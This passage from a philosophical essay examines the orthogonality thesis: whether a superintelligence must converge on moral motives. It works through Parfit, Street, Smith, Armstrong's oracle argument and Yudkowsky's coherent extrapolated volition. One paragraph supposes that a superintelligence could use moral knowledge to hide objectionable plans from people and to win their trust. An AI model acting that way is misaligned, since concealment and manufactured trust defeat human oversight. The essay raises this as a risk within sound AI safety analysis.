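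The argument therefore needs a sense of "bad" that does not depend on what the machine wants. In Häggström's two examples, killing everyone is bad because it would violate more of the Ten Commandments or because it would reduce the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. A Go-playing machine could accept that killing everyone is bad in one of these senses and still not mind. Even if realism is true and there are moral facts for the machine to know, the argument still needs internalism to explain why knowing them would motivate it.

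The third step is also less secure than it can look. Its defenders argue that a machine able to take over the world would have to know calculus, chemistry and a lot about people, so it would be odd if ethics were the one subject it couldn't learn. They add that people have used reflection to overcome evolved instincts, such as disgust at harmless practices. They give little weight to the existence of clever psychopaths, because clever people also disagree about the nature of consciousness, and a far better thinker might settle both questions.

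But ethics differs from the other subjects because false moral beliefs need not lead to practical failures. An engineer with false beliefs about calculus will eventually build a bridge that falls down, but false beliefs about cruelty won't affect his bridges. If those beliefs are consistent with one another, checking for contradictions won't expose them either. A superintelligence that began with strange moral assumptions could make them more coherent without getting closer to the truth. A defender of the convergence view has to say that reasoning does more than remove contradictions, and that a good enough thinker simply sees that some things are worth wanting. Many realists believe this about people, but it is much harder to show that it is true of every possible superintelligence.

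### How many philosophers accept the premises

Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers. Among metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, about 65% accept or lean towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. About 41% accept or lean towards internalism and 45% towards externalism. The survey had no question about moral scepticism, the view that we cannot know moral truths, but Dung says it plays only a minor role in current debates.

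Each premise is respectable, but the argument needs all of them to be true. If opinions about realism and internalism were unrelated, about 27% of metaethicists would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks that moral realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably lower. Some who hold both accept only conditional internalism, on which moral judgement motivates people who are, for example, psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Others think stronger desires can outweigh moral motivation. The argument needs a strong internalism that only some of those who hold both views would accept, though a minority of experts can be right.

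### What internalism says about a clever amoralist

Dung grants strong internalism for the sake of argument but denies that it makes a superintelligence moral. He treats it as a conceptual claim about what must be true of someone before we can say that she is making a moral judgement, not as a prediction about what will happen in a mind that learns some ethics.

Strong internalists accept that a professor of moral philosophy could write excellent papers, give her friends good advice about right and wrong, and feel no inclination to do what is right. They say that she, like the thief who feels no reluctance to steal, isn't making a sincere moral judgement. She lacks the motivation, and Dung notes that this has nothing to do with how intelligent she is. A superintelligence could be like her. It could announce that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips, and strong internalism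 would imply only that the announcement was not a sincere moral judgement, which Dung calls "not comforting."

A defender can answer that if killing is wrong and this machine doesn't sincerely judge that it is, then there is a truth the machine doesn't know, contrary to our assumption at the third step that it would know every knowable moral truth. The defender is right that strong internalism and the third step together imply a motive. But Dung's professor makes the third step doubtful. We believed it because a superintelligence would be better than us at finding things out, and the professor shows that someone can be excellent at working out the answers to moral questions without making sincere moral judgements.

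A man with no sense of humour could study comedy until he can predict which jokes will make an audience laugh, and he might write very good ones. If finding a joke funny requires being amused, he has never found one funny, but he is still an expert. To revive the argument, the defender would have to name a problem that a machine couldn't solve without making sincere moral judgements, and neither realism nor internalism supplies one.

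### If beliefs can motivate

David Hume held that no belief can motivate action without a desire. If he was right, a superintelligence could come to believe every moral truth without gaining a new motive. Bostrom notes that this would support the orthogonality thesis, but he doesn't want the thesis to depend on Hume's view. He describes three ways the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs motivate by themselves.

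An agent that knows what is right may have stronger desires to do something else. Häggström's example of human single-mindedness is a heroin addict who robs his poor old mother to pay for the next shot. The addict may know that this is wrong and wish he could stop. A superintelligence might want paperclips as badly as he wants heroin. Defenders reply that people often overcome strong desires when they see that something else matters more. Some people do, but the universal claim requires that every superintelligence would, including one designed to have an overwhelming desire.

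Bostrom's reply protects less than it seems to, because even a faint moral motive in every superintelligence would make the possibility reading false. The reply still supports the claim that a superintelligence could be disposed to do almost anything, which is enough to make it dangerous.

Bostrom also suggests that an agent could have any level of intelligence without acquiring the beliefs that motivate. A critic in *Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion of Bostrom's work, is inclined to accept a version of the argument from motivating beliefs but admits that this point is harder to answer. Bostrom only has to show that a superintelligence could remain ignorant of ethics, not that it would. It might, for example, never have developed whatever faculty moral understanding requires. The best reply for a defender of the argument is that a general reasoner doesn't acquire its knowledge subject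 by subject, so it could not easily excel at everything else and remain ignorant of ethics. That would make moral ignorance unlikely in a superintelligence, but the argument works only if it is impossible.

Finally, someone might build a system in which nothing plays the role that beliefs and desires play in us, and a theory about how beliefs affect desires wouldn't apply to it. The same critic replies only that such a system is hard to imagine. It is hard to imagine, since anything that plans must represent how the world is and which outcomes to bring about, and these representations look a lot like beliefs and desires. Of the three possibilities, a defender can most reasonably doubt this one.

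### The same planning for any goal

Besides the gaps in these arguments, there are direct reasons to think that a superintelligence need not have a moral motive. Bostrom's basic reason is that an intelligent search for the best plan can serve any goal. Suppose that a planner lists possible actions, predicts the result of each, scores the results and picks the action with the highest score. The planner uses its goal only in the scoring. If we change the score from "number of lives saved" to "number of paperclips", it can list actions and predict results exactly as well as before.

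Armstrong thinks the word "rational" makes moral convergence sound more plausible than it is. "All rational beings would follow the same morality" sounds sensible, but "all superefficient algorithms would accomplish the same task" sounds ridiculous. He repeats an online commentator's question about how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. Dung adds evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize a numerical reward that its designers specify. Researchers can train systems to maximize almost any reward, with exceptions such as rewards that come too rarely to learn from. Some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles forever because doing so scored points.

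A defender can answer that a chess computer has no idea what hunger is, whereas a superintelligence would understand it very well. Armstrong concedes that many minds, including ours, don't have a separate scoring component. Dung leaves open whether training on an arbitrary reward could produce the ability to solve a wide range of difficult real-world problems. These are fair points against relying on chess programs, but they don't give a reason to think that understanding hunger makes a machine want to end it.

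Armstrong also argues that designers who expected convergence would do everything they could to prevent it. This has force against someone who accepts that immoral superintelligences are possible but says that we would never manage to build one. It has little force against someone who thinks that they are impossible, because it assumes that an immoral superintelligence can exist. If intelligence does bring morality with it, the designers would fail however hard they tried.

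### Joining an oracle to any goal

Armstrong's oracle argument does not depend on that premise. An oracle, in his sense, is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, such as what would happen if we adopted a certain policy. Suppose we could build one and connect it to an AI of ordinary human ability that wants paperclips. Before acting, this second AI asks the oracle what each of its options would lead to, then chooses the one that leads to the most paperclips. Together they form a system that plans with superhuman skill and wants paperclips. If no such system is possible, either oracles are impossible or something prevents anyone from connecting them to the wrong goal.

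It is odd to think that oracles are impossible, because every superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its own actions. Anyone who denies orthogonality has to say that minds with certain goals can have this ability but would lose it if their goals changed.

The defender could reply that the human-level AI might not think of the right questions, so the pair would be less than superintelligent. But the AI could ask the oracle which questions to ask, or ask for a plan and then check how many paperclips the plan would yield. The defender could also say that the oracle, being superintelligent, would itself be moral, and would refuse to help or would lie. This is consistent, but it implies that nobody could build a superintelligent machine that just answers questions, and that accurate prediction is enough to make a system moral. Or the defender could say that the pair is two agents,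 so no single superintelligence wants paperclips. I don't think that matters much, because the pair would be just as deadly, and the universal view would be true only because of how we count minds.

Armstrong suggests that even if every superintelligence loves humanity, we might be able to trick one into making paperclips. It might agree to make them for a day if we promised it something good enough afterwards. We could switch it off that evening without keeping the promise, and start a fresh copy the next morning with the same offer. A superintelligence might well see through this, and Armstrong admits that the trick may not work, but he argues that those who deny orthogonality must expect every such trick to fail.

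Perhaps a mind cannot improve itself beyond a certain point without general philosophical ability, the kind needed for confused problems that nobody knows how to formalize, and perhaps this ability leads any mind that has it to adopt one particular goal. If so, all designers who tried to give such a mind a different goal would fail, for the same reason that oracles would. Nobody can currently rule out this hypothesis, because we understand philosophical ability so poorly. But its supporters have not explained why being good at philosophy would change what an agent wants, or why the goal it settled on would be a moral one.

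## The view that moral truth binds all rational agents but need not move intelligent ones

Someone who believes in moral truth can admit that an immoral superintelligence is possible and still hold that morality applies to it. On this view, a machine that kills people to make paperclips acts wrongly, even if no argument would stop it. This leaves room for two kinds of convergence that are not limited to humans. All capable inquirers might reach the same moral beliefs, although some would not care about morality. Or all fully rational agents might be moral, although an agent could be extremely intelligent without being fully rational.

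Orthogonality does not imply moral relativism, the idea that all moralities are equally well founded. Arbital explains that a paperclip maximizer can take people apart for their atoms without disagreeing with them about the value of human life, because it has only worked out which action leads to the most paperclips. Its success would confirm its prediction about paperclips but would not show whether the action was justified. A moral realist can therefore accept that such a machine is possible, unless she thinks that moral truth motivates everyone who understands it. Arbital calls that position "universalist moral internalism" and accepts that it contradicts orthogonality.

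### Moral knowledge without moral concern

Suppose a superintelligence wants only paperclips, and a foundation pays it to write a book about what rich people owe to the poor. It reads the literature, finds two popular principles that conflict in a case nobody has considered, revises one of them and answers the likely objections. It can do all this without caring about the poor, because the problems have better and worse answers and it wants the fee. The book persuades thousands of readers to give away a tenth of their income, but the superintelligence still spends all of its own income on making paperclips.

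The machine is much like the one Dung imagines. A motivational externalist can simply say that it believes the rich ought to give, just as its readers do, but isn't motivated by that belief. Most people who are convinced they should give, but don't, feel at least a little guilty. The externalist thinks this guilt is a common effect of the belief, not part of it.

A strong internalist would say, as in Dung's reply to Häggström, that a machine with no moral motive only talks as if it made moral judgements. She therefore can't accept that all superintelligences share our moral beliefs while some have no moral motive. Externalists and conditional internalists can accept this belief-only convergence, since both think that some agents can make sincere moral judgements without being moved by them.

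It is harder to show that every superintelligence would reach the same moral beliefs. The machine in the example profits from books that people find convincing. If people are mostly right about morality, convincing books will be much like true ones. But a machine that wrote for slave owners in ancient Rome might have sold more copies by defending slavery. To do this well, it would need an excellent theory of what Romans thought was right, but it would not need to know whether they were correct.

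A defender can answer that thinking takes a superintelligence little effort, so it would probably settle the further question anyway. Perhaps it would, but this is a better reason to believe that it could find out the moral truth than that it must. The thesis is most plausible for agents who investigate ethics because they want the right answer. A paperclip maximizer may want the right answer only when it helps make paperclips.

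Even if every superintelligence knew the moral truth, that knowledge would not by itself protect us. A machine that understood our morality perfectly would know which of its plans we would object to, and so which to hide from us. It would also know what to say to earn our trust. Its knowledge would be useful to us if we could make it report its moral beliefs honestly or want to act on them. But both depend on what the machine wants, and having the right beliefs makes neither easier to achieve.

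### Parfit's Tuesdays

Someone who wants to keep the link between morality and motivation can instead limit the claim to what fully rational agents would want. The claim then doesn't apply to an agent that isn't fully rational, however intelligent it is. Bostrom illustrates the gap between intelligence and full rationality with an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Parfit imagines a man who cares about pleasure and pain in the usual way, except that he doesn't care at all about what will happen to him on any future Tuesday. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than a mild pain on any other day. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays, and when Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit argues that this preference is irrational in itself.

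Bostrom takes no stand on whether Parfit is right and needs only the weaker point that the man is "not necessarily unintelligent". The man could predict, plan and choose means perfectly well while lacking some sensitivity to what Parfit would call objective reasons. Bostrom's thesis is about the first three abilities, because we need to know about them to predict what a system will do.

A critic might doubt that the man plans so well. Suppose he expects a mild pain on Wednesday, and on Monday he pays £10 to have agony on Tuesday instead. When the agony starts, he minds it, so he pays another £10 to stop it and have the mild pain on Wednesday. He has lost £20 and suffered some agony for nothing. But he loses out because he lacks foresight. A highly intelligent agent with the same preferences would have foreseen this on Monday, and would have kept his money or made the arrangement impossible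 to cancel. The objection doesn't apply to a paperclip maximizer, because its preferences are the same every day.

Let R(*x*) mean that *x* is fully rational, S(*x*) that *x* is superintelligent, and M(*x*) that *x* has the moral motive *m*. The convergence claim is that, necessarily, every fully rational agent has the motive (□∀*x*(R(*x*) → M(*x*))). Orthogonality implies that there could be a superintelligence without it (◇∃*x*(S(*x*) ∧ ¬M(*x*))). Both can be true, but together they imply that there could be a superintelligence that is not fully rational (◇∃*x*(S(*x*) ∧ ¬R(*x*))). Anyone who accepts both claims has to explain what such a superintelligence would lack.

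### Street's coherent eccentrics

Sharon Street denies that Parfit's man has to be missing anything. In a 2009 paper she defends future-Tuesday-indifference and discusses what she calls ideally coherent eccentrics, agents who want bizarre or monstrous things although their values are consistent and they have the facts right. The standard monstrous example is an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants to torture people for fun and whose other values all fit with this one. As a constructivist, Street holds that an agent's reasons depend on what follows from the agent's existing values. On this view, if Caligula has made no mistake by his own standards, he has reason to torture. Many philosophers treat this conclusion as an objection to constructivism, but Street accepts it.

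Street argues that the Tuesday man seems irrational partly because we don't imagine him in enough detail. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post about her paper, she separates two versions of him. In one, his attitude changes at midnight, so his Monday self and his Tuesday self are almost at war. In the other, whom she calls Indy, the indifference lasts through Tuesday. She supposes that some odd evolutionary history has made Indy feel detached from pain on Tuesdays, as a Buddhist monk might from the pain of hot coals. Since Indy doesn't really suffer on Tuesdays, it seems quite sensible for him to schedule his painful operations then.

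The post objects that Indy prefers to have pain when it won't make him suffer, as many people would, and that this preference isn't really about Tuesdays. If his captors locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice one day that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday. To test him, we can offer him a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday caused by a machine that also makes him believe it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself. If he chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's original man.

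The test shows that the example of Indy is a poor defence of the original man, but it doesn't refute Street's general view. Someone who thinks that reasons come from an agent's own values can say that the man who chooses Tuesday is very strange but makes no mistake. The two sides are left with opposite intuitions about him.

Whether Street or Parfit is right does not matter for the possibility reading of orthogonality, since both allow for an agent who plans well and wants something terrible. It matters a great deal for convergence. If Street is right, consistent and fully informed agents need not arrive at the same morality, and Caligula could be as rational as anyone. If Parfit is right, Caligula fails to respond to reasons that apply to him, but this need not make him worse at getting what he wants.

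### Whom Parfit's Convergence Claim covers

Parfit defends objective reasons in *On What Matters* (2011). He thinks the nature of agony gives us a reason to want to avoid it, whatever else we want. He seems to have meant normative truths like this one, about what we have reason to do or want, to apply very widely. Baumann (2018), in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, cites Parfit's remarks that pain would be bad in any possible world, and that rational beings in any world would have reasons to achieve their rational aims.

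Parfit's Convergence Claim is narrower. Janaway quotes it in full in *Attitudes to suffering*. Parfit predicts that "we would have similar normative beliefs" if everyone knew all the relevant non-normative facts, used the same normative concepts, had understood the arguments and thought about them carefully, and was free from distorting influences. Elsewhere he writes "we would nearly all", a version that also appears in the abstract of *Nietzsche's Mountain* (2017), a chapter about the claim. A single dissenter would not refute this weaker version.

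Parfit's convergence claim is about beliefs. If it is true, we can infer what people would think about cruelty under good conditions, but we can infer what they would want only if such beliefs motivate them. Parfit makes this empirical prediction to answer the argument from disagreement. He thinks that if well-informed, unbiased people still disagreed about what matters, we could not rationally believe that any of us can recognise normative truths. His answer therefore requires agreement among people who think carefully about ethics, but no prediction about what a machine would believe.

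If we read "everyone" to include machines, the conditions would exclude the difficult ones. Häggström's Go-playing machine means "fewer games won" by "negative utility", so it doesn't use our normative concepts. Its dissent would therefore not count against the claim, but we also couldn't use the claim to predict how the machine will behave.

Parfit treats Friedrich Nietzsche similarly. Nietzsche wrote that suffering had caused every improvement in humanity, and he sometimes seems to deny that it is bad at all. Parfit replies that Nietzsche reasoned badly about this because he needed to come to terms with his own suffering, and that he would not have disagreed if he had understood "bad" in Parfit's sense. Janaway thinks Nietzsche would still have disagreed. He reads Nietzsche as holding that we have reason to want suffering when we can give it meaning through growth, so suffering as such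 has no fixed value. Parfit thought there was already enough agreement that suffering is bad for the sufferer. If Janaway is right, people could disagree even about this without any of them being confused.

Parfit also argued for a different kind of convergence, between moral theories. In his version of Kantianism, we should follow the principles that everyone could rationally will. Rule consequentialists favour the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them, and contractualists favour those that nobody could reasonably reject. Parfit thought that all three would arrive at the same principles. Baumann objects that the theories would still give incompatible explanations of why an act is wrong. Whoever is right, a paperclip maximizer could know all three theories, see that each forbids an act, and still do it.

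### Smith's fully rational agents

Michael Smith claims in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that all fully rational agents would converge in their desires, and that there are no normative reasons unless they would. Sobel's *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999) describes Smith's fully rational agent as having all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and as deliberating correctly. Correct deliberation includes imagining her options properly, choosing effective means, not being depressed or apathetic, and wanting her desires to be coherent and justified as a whole. Smith allows for differences of taste, since someone who prefers beer can agree that a person who prefers wine has a reason to go to the wine bar. His main evidence for convergence is that moral argument tends to produce agreement, and has sometimes done so on questions that once looked hopeless.

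Sobel doubts that this history supports the thesis. People have often come to agree because they shared a moral vocabulary and an upbringing, because dissenters could not object, or because they followed religious teaching. Smith needs cases in which facts and good reasoning led people with radically different initial desires to agree. His thesis also covers all possible agents, not only existing humans. Counting only existing humans would, in Sobel's phrase, be "as if we could make ourselves right by killing dissenters". Even an excellent record of human agreement would be weak evidence about a mind that started with no human desires.

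Sobel's discussion of taste raises a further problem for Smith. Sobel borrows Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Gibbard's dislike of spinach is a taste, because he is willing to eat it in any situation in which he would like it. His opposition to cruelty is an ideal, because he wants not to be cruel even in situations in which he would want to be. Smith can explain away differences of taste, but full convergence requires fully rational agents to have the same ideals.

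A paperclip maximizer's goal works like an ideal. The machine wants there to be many paperclips even in a future where someone has reprogrammed it to want staples. Nothing in Smith's list obviously removes this desire, since the machine could have only true beliefs, imagine every option vividly and choose its means perfectly. Its desires would be far more coherent than ours, because it wants only one thing for its own sake. Smith could say that the desire isn't justified, but he would then need to explain why deliberating would lead the machine to see this.

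On Smith's view, if even one possible paperclip maximizer met his standard of rationality without converging with other rational agents, no human being would have a reason to avoid pain. Sobel finds it hard to take seriously that our reasons depend on universal agreement. If I would enjoy chocolate ice cream more than vanilla, he thinks, that is enough to give me a reason to choose it, whatever other rational agents would want.

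### What full rationality would have to include

Sobel notes that there is an easy way to guarantee convergence, which is to say that nobody has deliberated properly until she reaches the approved conclusions. If full rationality includes caring about other people, then all fully rational agents care about other people, and a paperclip maximizer isn't fully rational. This is true by definition and gives us no protection. Arbital makes the point with Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures that surround a star to collect its energy. If a machine is able to build them, it doesn't matter whether our definitions allow us to call it intelligent or its ends reasonable. (Müller and Cannon's distinction between instrumental and general intelligence raises the same question about the word "intelligence" itself.)

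Smith's standard of rationality describes how an agent deliberates, not what she must conclude. But a superintelligence would probably come closer to most of that standard than any human has, because it would have fewer false beliefs and make fewer mistakes in choosing means. If true beliefs and good deliberation were enough to make any agent moral, a superintelligence would probably be moral too, and if its intelligence guaranteed true beliefs and good deliberation, the convergence thesis would contradict orthogonality. If they aren't enough, Caligula can meet Smith's standard and still torture people.

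The standard of rationality has to include some ability that brings moral motives with it and that a superintelligence can lack. Otherwise the view either conflicts with orthogonality or is true only by definition. The best candidate is the ability to respond to objective reasons, as Parfit understands them. A defender might hope that this ability comes with intelligence in practice, even if not necessarily. We already expect a superintelligence to respond to reasons for belief, such as the evidence for a theory, and responding to the badness of agony might be the same ability applied to a different subject.

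But a machine may need to respond to evidence to achieve its goals without needing to respond to suffering, just as it may need true beliefs about calculus but not about cruelty. A machine built to make paperclips will make fewer if it ignores evidence, so anyone trying to make it more capable has a reason to correct this. It need not make any fewer if it knows exactly how much a person is suffering but gives that no weight. Nobody has shown that a superintelligence must be able to respond to the badness of suffering, and it could outwit us without that ability.

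## The view that idealized humans would agree while other minds need not

Many people who worry about AI think that humans might agree about morality after enough thought, but that a superintelligence need not agree with them. On this view, agreement depends on shared starting points. Humans have much the same emotions and ways of reasoning, so an argument that moves one of us has a good chance of moving another. A machine without them could follow every step of the argument without caring about its conclusion. This view is compatible with all three readings of the orthogonality thesis, since it is not a claim about what intelligence alone does to an agent's goals.

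Eliezer Yudkowsky has done a lot to spread this view. At sixteen he believed that anyone who wanted a friendly AI only had to build a powerful self-improving machine and let it run. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he calls this a huge philosophical blunder and proposes that a superintelligence should start from whatever humans would agree on.

### Why humans might share a starting point

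In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that complex adaptations in a sexually reproducing species must be universal because of how natural selection builds them. An eye or a wing depends on many genes. Suppose gene B is useful only to animals that also have gene A. While A is rare, most animals that inherit B gain nothing from it, so there is little selection for B until A is nearly universal. Or suppose an adaptation needs six genes, each with an independent frequency of one in ten. The chance of an animal having all six is 0.1^6, or one in a million, so the adaptation appears too rarely for selection to have much effect. Members of a species can still differ in small ways, as when one bird has slightly smoother feathers than another, but they share complex adaptations such as wings.

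If this is true of wings, it should also be true of the complicated parts of the brain. Yudkowsky cites Donald Brown's list of human universals, traits such as storytelling, promising and jealousy that are so common that anthropologists hardly bother to report them. He allows one exception, for differences between the sexes, because selection can favour different emotions in men and women and neither sex can drive the other to extinction.

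Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, had already made a similar argument to psychologists, many of whom doubted that people with such different genes could share one human nature. They add that sexual reproduction would break up any complex adaptation that only some people had, because children inherit a mixture of their parents' genes and would rarely get the whole set it required. Inherited differences in personality are therefore mostly differences of degree within machinery that everyone has. Tooby and Cosmides think many of these differences are side effects of something unrelated to personality, such as the protection from parasites that people gain by being biochemically unlike their neighbours.

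None of this implies that people will think alike. Tooby and Cosmides distinguish the psychology people are born with from the psychology they display, which also depends on their surroundings. A female ant becomes a worker or a queen depending on what she eats. Similarly, a man who grew up amid a blood feud and a man who grew up in a quiet suburb could have the same capacities for anger and loyalty but disagree about revenge. Idealization might remove this disagreement if it comes from their circumstances. But shared motives can also divide people. If everyone puts their own children first, two fathers whose sons want the same job will want different outcomes.

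Readers of Yudkowsky's post also questioned the biology. Some versions of a gene are useful only while they are rare, so selection can maintain several versions indefinitely, as it seems to have done with blood types. One commenter suspects that it has done the same with personality types. Another notes that a gene B that helps only in combination with gene A can spread when just 20% of the population has A, provided that B does no harm without it. B's advantage is then a fifth of what it would be if everyone had A, which may still be enough. These points count against "necessarily universal", but it is still very likely that nearly all humans have the same basic mental equipment.

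Even among people with the same basic psychology, small differences can produce large moral disagreements. Suppose two women have all the same emotions, but one feels the suffering of strangers twice as strongly as the other. They could know all the same facts and still disagree about how much to give to the poor. The evolutionary argument makes it plausible that each could understand the other's reasons and feel some of their force, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that they would eventually agree.

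### How unlike us other minds could be

Differences between people look small beside the differences between possible minds. The personalities of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to us, but Bostrom says that someone who saw their brains side by side might not be able to tell which was whose. He pictures human minds as a "small and fairly tight cluster" in the space of possible minds. Yudkowsky's map in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008) shows humanity as a tiny dot. He likens asking what AIs will want to asking what everything that isn't a duck will want. He thinks that two AI designs could be less alike than a person and a petunia, which both make their energy with the same molecular machine.

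The anatomical comparisons are less informative than they look. We can't infer from the similarity of Arendt's and Hill's brains that they would have agreed about politics. Bostrom accepts that differences that look small can have profound effects, and one commenter replied that every English document contains the word "the", but *Hamlet* is still not much like a restaurant menu. The comparisons do help us see that we have only argued about ethics with other humans, so our experience may be a poor guide to what would persuade other minds.

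In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), Yudkowsky calls compulsion "a property of minds that process arguments", and not of the arguments themselves. Suppose a machine signals that it accepts an argument when one of its transistors outputs +3 volts. An engineer could build an almost identical machine with an extra part that changes the output to −3 volts at that moment, however good the argument was. Yudkowsky thinks people who expect every mind to accept the same arguments make a mistake like that of the artists who drew old science fiction magazine covers, an example Bostrom borrows from him. The covers showed a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress, because the artist assumed the insect would find her attractive as he did. Yudkowsky allows that some arguments might persuade every human with an intact brain, but this is a much weaker claim than that they would persuade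 every possible mind.

People have cited the lack of universally compelling arguments as a refutation of moral realism. As *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* (2013) explains, Yudkowsky meant the point to apply to mathematics and science too. An engineer could build a machine that rejects the proof that there is no largest prime, and the proof would still be sound. The example therefore leaves open whether there are moral truths. It also doesn't show that a superintelligent mind could resist moral arguments, which a defender of universal convergence would deny.

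### When a disagreement is about the same thing

In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines Bob, who thinks abortion is wrong, and Sally, who thinks it isn't. Each believes that most people who knew the facts and heard the arguments would come to share their view. If Bob and Sally share a standard, as they think, they are trying to answer the same question, and at least one of them is mistaken. Bob could even be mistaken about what his own morality implies. He might have false beliefs about what a foetus can feel, or still be influenced, without noticing, by a Christian upbringing he no longer trusts.

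A paperclip maximizer and a pencil maximizer want different things, but they aren't disagreeing about a shared question, and neither is mistaken. Yudkowsky warns against thinking of human opponents this way. He suggests that even a psychopath shares our moral standard if the psychopath, once fully informed, would take a pill to make himself care about other people.

The philosopher Richard Chappell, whose criticism prompted the post, thinks that Sally and Bob would disagree even if no argument could ever bring them together. He thinks moral standards must be common to all fully reasonable agents, but some people may be too unreasonable to see what those standards require. Yudkowsky has to say that if their ideals really differ, Sally and Bob only thought they were disagreeing, because they meant different things by "wrong". I find this hard to believe about two people arguing over abortion,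 and I count it as a real weakness of his view. But accepting Chappell's account would not make a paperclip maximizer care about morality.

The psychopath's pill also shows that the claim of agreement depends heavily on who counts as a normal human. One commenter expected that many ordinary people would take a pill that made them psychopaths if the social consequences were small. Another, in *The basic ev-bio necessity behind the psychological unity of human brains*, objected that it begs the question to call people at the extremes defective and then say that everyone else would agree. If idealizing people includes curing those who disagree, we learn very little about human beings from the fact that idealized humans agree.

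### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for what a superintelligence should do starts from an ordinary example of helping someone. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but we know it is in box B. If we hand him box A, we do what he said but not what he wanted. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his volition. Extrapolating it means working out what he would choose if he knew what we know.

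Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this to all of humanity. The AI would act on what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had spent longer growing up together. Each condition deals with a different way in which people's wishes can mislead. Knowing more would correct Fred's wish for box A, which rests on a false belief. Thinking faster would help if he wanted some elaborate scheme that he would drop after a week of looking for a simpler one. The third condition applies if Fred wants to kill Steve, supposedly because Steve is dangerous but really because he hates him. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, so the plan would horrify him if he were more like the person he hopes to become. The last condition is included because people change one another's minds, so the AI should not predict what each of us would become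 in isolation.

The further the AI extrapolates, the less reliable its predictions become. Yudkowsky names three problems for it to measure:

- Spread: how unpredictable someone's extrapolated wishes are.
- Muddle: how far they contradict one another.
- Distance: how hard it would be to explain them to the person as he is now.

Humanity's wishes are coherent where many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and few others strongly object. The firm wish of 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and muddled preference of 60%, so coherence is not a majority vote. Yudkowsky also wants the AI to require much more agreement before steering us into a particular future than before keeping us out of one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow. That is a good reason to stop anyone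 from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but not to fill our lives with cheesecake today.

He soon had second thoughts about including these rules from the beginning, because they might make it too hard for humanity to replace a bad first design. CEV is meant as a starting point. Its main purpose is to work out what system people would want in its place, and that system might not extrapolate anyone's wishes at all.

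### How much agreement CEV needs

CEV does not assume that idealized humans would agree about everything, and Yudkowsky says it would not force their volitions to cohere. In his view, if humanity turns out not to want anything coherent, the AI should shut down without doing harm. Where the future depends on decisions people have not yet made, the AI should leave their options open.

He does give reasons to hope for agreement. Many disputes depend on factual mistakes or bad solutions to practical problems, so people who knew more and thought faster should disagree less. He also suggests that people's loving wishes reinforce one another while their hateful wishes cancel out. Israelis and Palestinians may hate each other, as may Indians and Pakistanis, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone.

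This works best when two groups hate each other about equally. If nearly everyone despises a small minority, the minority's objections may be too few to cancel the hatred, even with rules that make objecting easier than agreeing. Much moral disagreement also has little to do with hatred. People who eat meat don't usually hate cows, but if extrapolation left most people content to eat meat, a few vegetarians would still think the result was monstrous.

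Yudkowsky raises a similar worry, which he calls "a real possibility". If only 20% of people are nice, or would become nice under extrapolation, the other 80% might support a rule that anyone can do what they like with their own computers, including creating conscious beings to torture them. The rule would not harm the people who voted for it, so only the 20% would object. Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely that most people have no wish to be better than they are, but admits that this is just an intuition.

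His main safeguard is a person he calls the Last Judge, who might see the predicted outcome but could only approve it or stop the project. If the first attempt failed, he would let the programmers try a different idealization, such as one that starts with slightly more altruistic people. He would want them to stop after about three tries, so that they didn't end up just searching for a version of humanity that agreed with them. This limit is sensible, but it makes agreement look less secure. If slightly different ways of idealizing the same people led to different moralities, it would be hard to say which one humanity really wanted.

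Even modest agreement might matter a great deal. Someone from an isolated tribe who has never heard of paperclips or solar systems would still not want anyone to turn solar systems into paperclips. Yudkowsky suggests that a first CEV might only give humanity emergency help, on matters where nearly everyone's extrapolated wishes agree. He has also argued that human values are fragile, so that a future shaped by only some of them could be worthless. If he is right, the help would have to leave people free to decide the rest.

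### Lewis's question about "us"

Philosophers had already proposed defining value in terms of what people would want under better conditions. Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989) debated such theories in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, and Smith later argued that fully rational agents would converge. Lewis's paper starts from the rough idea that values are what we are disposed to value. More precisely, values are exactly those things of the right kind that we would tend to value under ideal conditions. Lewis then asks which conditions are ideal and who "we" are.

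The definition's implications for a paperclip maximizer depend on who counts as "we". If "we" includes every possible mind, human welfare is not a value, because the maximizer is indifferent to it. If "we" means human beings, human welfare can be a value whatever the maximizer wants. The word could also mean the speaker and people sufficiently like her, in which case Sally's values might not be Bob's. On this last reading, it is easy to reach agreement by shrinking the group, but the agreement then gives Bob no reason to listen to Sally.

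Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls non-convergence a recurring problem for dispositional theories of value. These theories hold that something is a value when it would produce a certain response in us, so it is unclear what to say if only some of us would respond that way.

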